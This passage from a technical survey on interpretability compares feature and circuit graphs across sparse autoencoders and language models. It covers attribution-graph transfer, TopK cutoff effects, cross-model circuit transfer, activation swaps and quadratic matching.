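A's graph therefore follows exactly from B's. This transfer theorem works for dictionaries of different sizes and doesn't require any feature to have a single partner. One-to-one matching is the special case where $M$ and $N$ only reorder and rescale features.

Li trained SAEs from six seeds on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with at most 32 active at a time. Li then fitted $M$ and $N$ for every ordered pair of seeds, using positive weights and at most 32 features of B for each feature of A. The score is the share of the squared norm of A's graph that the transferred graph reproduces. A perfect transfer scores 1, and predicting no edges scores 0.

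| Partners allowed for each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| One, not shared with any other feature | 0.22 |
| One, which other features may share | 0.25 |
| Up to 2 | 0.34 |
| Up to 4 | 0.40 |
| Up to 8 | 0.46 |
| Up to 16 | 0.52 |
| Up to 32 | 0.57 |

Allowing features to share a partner raises the score by only 0.03, so requiring one-to-one matches isn't the main problem. Most features have no close single counterpart, as the reappearance rates of single features suggested. At layer 3, only 20% of the directions had a close fit with a single partner (a cosine of about 0.9 or more). At layer 4, 76% of the encoder weights had no close fit even with 32 partners.

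Errors at the two ends of an edge multiply. If the Jacobian were random, the expected score for one-to-one pairs would be the squared cosine at one end times the squared cosine at the other. Pairs with cosines of 0.7, the usual threshold for a match, would reproduce only $0.7^2 \cdot 0.7^2 = 0.24$ of the graph. A real Jacobian isn't random, but the calculation shows how reasonable matches between features can give a poor match between edges.

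The score of 0.57 also needs a baseline, because 32 directions chosen from 16,384 can partly fit almost any vector in a 512-dimensional space. When Li randomly rotated B's directions, which destroys any correspondence, the sparse maps still scored 0.13. Two SAEs with the same starting weights but a different order of training data scored 0.35 with one-to-one matching and 0.64 with sparse maps, so different starting weights explain only part of the mismatch.

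### Features just below the cutoff

Attribution graphs usually include only active features. If we restrict A's graph in this way but keep every feature of B, the sparse maps reproduce 0.85 of it. If B's graph also keeps only its own active features, the score drops to 0.47. One-to-one matching scores 0.36 under the same restriction, so the sparse maps lose much of their advantage over it.

The drop comes from the TopK rule, which here allows 32 active features. Suppose the encoder weights of one feature in A equal 0.6 times those of feature Y in B plus 0.8 times those of feature Z. If an earlier feature has an edge of 1 to both Y and Z, its edge to A's feature is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. But if Y is active and Z has the 33rd highest score, B's graph leaves Z out and the transferred edge falls to 0.6, even though the relation between the two dictionaries hasn't changed. The theorem holds for restricted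 graphs only if the maps give no weight to B's inactive features.

Li calls a feature's distance from the cutoff its margin. To check that small margins explain the drop, Li put inactive features of B back into the graph, starting with those closest to the cutoff. Restoring the closest tenth recovered 73% of the lost score, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. Researchers comparing TopK graphs should therefore keep the features just below the cutoff.

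The cutoff causes errors within a single network too. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, switching off one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. An ordinary attribution graph misses these changes because it keeps the original set of active features. On one Pythia-70M pair, its median error was 0.739, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. Adding the predicted changes to all the scores and choosing the top features again reduced the error to 0.121.

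However, this correction made predictions of the network's behaviour worse. Li put the predicted activations back into the network and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error was 0.285 with the corrected graph, 0.146 with the ordinary graph and 0.237 when predicting no change. When features cross the cutoff, the SAE's reconstruction changes more than the real activations do, and a change in the part the SAE fails to reconstruct cancels the excess. The drop from 0.85 to 0.47 may therefore exaggerate how differently the two dictionaries describe what matters for the output.

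Everything above concerns two dictionaries of one small network, which is an easier case than two networks. The transfer theorem applies only when the Jacobian is the same on both sides. If network B were an exact copy of network A except for a rotated residual stream, undoing the rotation would make the Jacobians equal. Separately trained networks can also distribute computation differently across layers, so the connections between their features may differ even if every feature has a perfect match in the other network.

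### From a small model to a larger one

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, transferred circuits between language models of different sizes. Their nodes are attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, so the graphs are small. The Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters has 528 nodes, and the one with 3 billion has 700. For each task, an attribution method gives every node in the smaller model an importance score, and a learned matrix $T$ converts these scores into predictions for the larger model:

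$$\hat{s}_{\text{large}} = s_{\text{small}}\,T$$

The entry $T_{ij}$ measures how much the importance of node $i$ in the small model adds to the predicted importance of node $j$ in the large one. The matrix transfers a ranking of nodes but contains no information about the edges between them. It can also spread one node's importance over many nodes in the large model, so it doesn't pair each node with a single counterpart.

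Shao and colleagues train $T$ without needing to know the larger model's circuit. They run the larger model on a prompt and on a corrupted version that changes the information needed for the answer. They then turn each predicted score into a number between 0 and 1. A node with the value 0.9 gets 90% of its activation from the original run and 10% from the corrupted run. Training adjusts $T$ to keep the output close to the one from the original prompt, with a penalty for relying on too many nodes.

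The evaluation keeps only the highest-ranked nodes intact, measures how much of the model's performance remains, and combines the results for circuits of different sizes. The table shows the average over six tasks for transfer from the 1-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion-parameter model. The tasks cover arithmetic, multiple-choice and science questions, and completing a sentence with the right name.

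| Source of the ranking | Average faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Random matrix | 0.25 |
| Fixed matrix that pairs layers by relative depth | 0.25 |
| Learned matrix with its columns shuffled | 0.27 |
| Learned matrix with the small model's scores shuffled | 0.30 |
| Learned matrix, tested on a task left out of training | 0.44 |
| Attribution on the larger model itself | 0.38 |

Shuffling either the scores or the matrix removes most of the gain, so the learned matrix uses information about which parts of the small model matter. On the easier set of science questions, though, shuffled scores still reached 0.40, against 0.47 for the real ones. The reference that the transferred circuits beat was also weak, since attribution on the larger model did no better than a random matrix on subtraction.

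Transfer was much less successful between other models. The next table shows the results on multiple-choice questions, using the best training setup for each pair. The last column is the ratio of the two scores after subtracting the random baseline from each.

| Models | Random baseline | Transferred circuit | Attribution on the larger model | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
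| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report higher recovery (28–50% for the last five pairs) because they divide the scores without subtracting the baseline. Once the baseline is subtracted, very little transfers between the Qwen models, even though both models in each pair come from the same family.

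Another matrix, trained to reproduce the larger model's own attribution scores, reached only 0.31 on tasks left out of training, compared with 0.44 for the matrix trained to preserve behaviour. Copying one model's attribution scores onto another is therefore a poor substitute for testing what the chosen parts do.

### How many edges survive retraining

Edges can change a great deal even when the correct pairing of nodes is known. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied two language models that generate text from left to right, and versions of them trained further as masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Each version started from the original model's weights, so its attention heads and feed-forward blocks need no matching.

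Kong and colleagues used 500 examples that both models solved to find the 1,000 edges with the largest attribution in each model. They then divided the number of edges the two models shared by the number that appeared in at least one model. The table also gives the approximate number of shared edges.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B and Dream | LLaMA-2-7B and DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a sentence with the right name | 0.193 (324 edges) | 0.088 (162 edges) |
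| Give a year later than the one in the prompt | 0.290 (450 edges) | 0.054 (102 edges) |
| Combine numbers to reach a target (Countdown) | 0.008 (16 edges) | 0.032 (62 edges) |
| Fill in a missing phrase | 0.225 (367 edges) | 0.018 (35 edges) |

They conclude that retraining preserves more of the original computation on the first two tasks, where the earlier text is enough to find the answer. The overlaps only partly support this, because the Qwen pair shares more edges on the missing-phrase task than on the name task. The depth of the computation gives clearer evidence. On Countdown, the attribution-weighted average layer moved from about 17 to 5 in both pairs. On the missing-phrase task it moved from about 13 to 4, while on the name task it moved slightly later.

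Part of the low overlap may come from the limit of 1,000 edges, which works like the TopK cutoff. An edge ranked 990th in one model and 1,010th in the other counts as missing. Comparing the edges' strengths without a limit would avoid this. Still, in the earlier example of random graphs with 30 edges per node, about a third of the edges had to recur to make it possible to recover the whole matching. On Countdown, fewer than 2% of the strongest edges recur in the Qwen pair, so a matcher that used only these edges would have little chance of finding the pairing.

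### Swapping information between networks

Two networks can have similar activations without using them in the same way. To test whether they do, *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) moves information from one network into the other and checks whether the receiving network's behaviour changes as expected. Suppose two networks each read a list of items and then produce one response per item. Network A has read three items and network B five. If both store the count in an interchangeable form, moving A's count into B should make B respond three times.

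The method learns a matrix $Q$ for each network, which rotates and scales its activations so that the relevant information lies in a few coordinates. It then replaces those coordinates in B with the ones from A:

$$h_B' = Q_B^{-1}\left[(I-S)\,Q_B h_B + S\,Q_A h_A\right]$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations of the two networks, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $S$ selects the coordinates to swap. Training uses swaps in both directions between the networks and swaps between different inputs to the same network. The score is the share of new trials with the expected behaviour, in the direction where that share is lower.

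Grant found that swaps worked well between two recurrent networks from different seeds, and that four coordinates were enough. Swapping hidden states between a recurrent network and a transformer worked poorly, although the states scored as similar on CKA and another correlational measure. A recurrent network reads the list one item at a time and carries a state forward, but the transformer recomputes the count from the earlier items at every step, so replacing one of its states has little lasting effect. A workshop version of Grant's paper reports successful transfers of a count between different architectures, so a difference in architecture alone doesn't rule out a successful swap.

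Swapping in both directions is a stricter test than stitching. A one-way map can use information that the first network stores but never uses itself, and it only has to produce one working state in the second network for each response. In Grant's experiments, stitching was almost perfect with a map of rank 2, while two-way swaps needed four dimensions. Even so, the learned rotation may not completely separate relevant from irrelevant activity.

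In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (ICLR 2026), Sun and Toneva test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They create variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or the other network, measuring closeness by how well linear maps translate between them. If the two networks use the same algorithm, the network's own variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0 if the variant is always closer.

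Sun and Toneva first tested whether connections between features carry over between networks using transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. They then tested trained models on completing a sentence with the right name. GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found that the families solve the task differently. However, a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

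These tests and edge comparisons can give different results. The earlier studies also found that larger Pythia models use more components for the same algorithm, so their circuits can't be isomorphic to those of smaller models, yet Sun and Toneva's test groups the models together. A poor match between two graphs is therefore weak evidence that the networks use different algorithms. A successful swap also shows that one network can use information from the other, which matching edges alone can't establish.

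Neither method produces a list of matching features, so both are better suited to checking a match than to finding one. Sun and Toneva's method also requires knowing in advance which components matter for the task. They prove that the difference between two networks' activations limits how much the networks' algorithms can differ, but the limit is loose when very different networks can implement the same algorithm.

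### Quadratic matching on feature graphs

No study appears to have run quadratic matching on the feature graphs of two separately trained models. Li's one-to-one matching and the transport plans of Suvorikova and colleagues score features pair by pair, without using the edges between features in the same dictionary.

The closest experiment is in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which introduces KronSAE, an SAE with a cheaper encoder. It uses the Fast Approximate QAP algorithm to match SAE features to those of a small autoencoder. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ contain the two sets of feature directions, the algorithm looks for the permutation matrix $P$ that maximises

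$$\|X^\top P Y\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(XX^\top P\,YY^\top P^\top)$$

The tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ each contain the inner products between features of one network, so this is the factorised form of quadratic assignment with inner products as edges. The method could therefore also compare networks that don't share an activation space.

The test used artificial data with 256 correlated components. An autoencoder compressed these to 64 numbers, and SAEs with 256 features learned to reconstruct the compressed data. After the matching, the test compared the table of inner products between features with the table of known correlations in the data. A score of 1 means that the two tables are proportional. The autoencoder itself scored 0.59, a standard TopK SAE scored 0.12, and the versions of KronSAE scored between 0.17 and 0.30.

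The aim was to compare SAE designs, so the result provides little evidence about whether quadratic matching finds the right partners. A low score could mean that the SAE failed to learn the structure or that the algorithm stopped at a poor local optimum. Both sets of features also describe the same 64-dimensional activations, so cosines between the two sets could have provided a linear matching.

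Testing the algorithm on language models is computationally feasible. For two dictionaries of 16,384 features each, one round takes on the order of 16,384³, or about 4.4 trillion, operations, which current hardware can handle. A good test would run two language models trained from different seeds on the same text. Features whose activations correlate strongly across the models would serve as known pairs, to check whether the algorithm can recover them from the edges within each model. Repeating the test with two SAEs trained on the same model would show how much of the error comes from the dictionaries and how much from differences between the models.
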